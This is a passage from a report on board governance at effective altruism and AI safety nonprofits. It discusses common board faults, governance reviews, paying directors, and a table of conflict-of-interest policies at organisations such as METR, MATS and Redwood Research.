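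Robcraft's project also listed common faults, including directors with close personal ties to the executives, directors who miss meetings, and boards that hardly ever disagree. He could think of only a handful of teams, among the several dozen he had worked with, that had none of these faults. He admitted that he had no real data, and teams that seek help with governance may have more problems than most.

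By late 2025 the service had expanded to reviews of whole organizations. The Good Governance Project's *Unweirding Boards* says that a reviewer talks to the chief executive, the chair, other directors and senior staff, reads recent board papers, and suggests a few priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. This could give a thin board an account of the charity that the chief executive didn't write. The project doesn't offer detailed legal advice, make decisions for a board, or mediate in a crisis.

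In one documented match, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative found a member of its audit committee through the directory. A committee is a sensible place to start, because a newcomer can learn how the charity works before taking on a director's full duties. But most candidates who sign up for a directory within effective altruism already know the movement, so founders can use it to meet strangers more easily than to bring a different way of thinking to the board.

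### Paying directors

Paying directors might attract people who can't afford to work unpaid. It is legal in the United States but uncommon. Wise wrote that Britain doesn't allow it, but a charity there can pay a trustee if it has specific legal authority to do so. Rethink Priorities, an American research organization that also hosts other groups' projects, had recently started trying it. Gooen wanted more American organizations to consider it.

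Paying directors need not cost much. Five directors who each work two hours a week for 50 weeks at $100 an hour would cost $50,000 a year. That is about 0.6 percent of what METR spent in 2024, but 10 percent of the budget of a charity that spends $500,000. A charity that pays its directors can also ask more of them, and can more easily confront one who hasn't read the accounts.

The objection to paying directors is that a director who wants to keep the fee has a reason not to annoy whoever influences reappointment. At a charity where the founder has that influence, pay could make oversight worse. A director who receives reasonable fees for board work can still count as independent on Form 990, so the tax return might not reveal the problem. Paid directors may also lose some legal protection, because the federal Volunteer Protection Act covers only people who receive no more than $500 a year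 beyond their expenses.

Paying directors makes most sense after a board has fixed terms and someone other than the chief executive runs appointments. Paying every director the same fixed fee would also give the chief executive less to bargain with.

### Who has adopted what

The table covers four alignment nonprofits and three organizations that left EV. It describes 2026 unless a cell gives another date. "Not checked" marks an open question, so the organization may have the policy or practice.

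| Organization | Published conflict policy | Openly advertised board seats | Directors employed by a funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | One for forum moderators, 2025 | Not checked | Not checked |
| 80,000 Hours | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| ARC | Not checked | Not checked | None known |
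| METR | Yes, on its funding and evaluations | Not checked | None known |
| MATS | Has a policy; publication not checked | Not checked | One at Longview, which may not fund MATS |
| Redwood Research | Summarized in its 2024 tax return | Not checked | None known at the end of 2024 |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Forum (2025) adopted a rule that moderators should tell one another about their conflicts of interest and let someone else lead when a conflict is large enough. As with the grantmaking rules, a moderator with a conflict can often still give an opinion. The rule covers disputes among forum users but not the Centre's board.

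A charity with a "yes" in the policy column may have a policy that doesn't cover its most likely conflict, a director who works for a major donor. Neither METR's published rules nor Redwood's policy clearly covers this case.

The column on advertised seats has no answers, so it is unclear whether the open searches of 2023 started a lasting practice or were a brief reaction to FTX.

Tax returns should fill some of the other gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Centre for the Governance of AI went to corporations with "Inc." in their names, which suggests that both now have American charities. A reader could compare the directors listed on their full returns with funders' staff pages. But charities don't have to report on Form 990 how they found their directors, so outsiders will learn whether a board seat was advertised only if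 the charity tells them or someone saves the advertisement.
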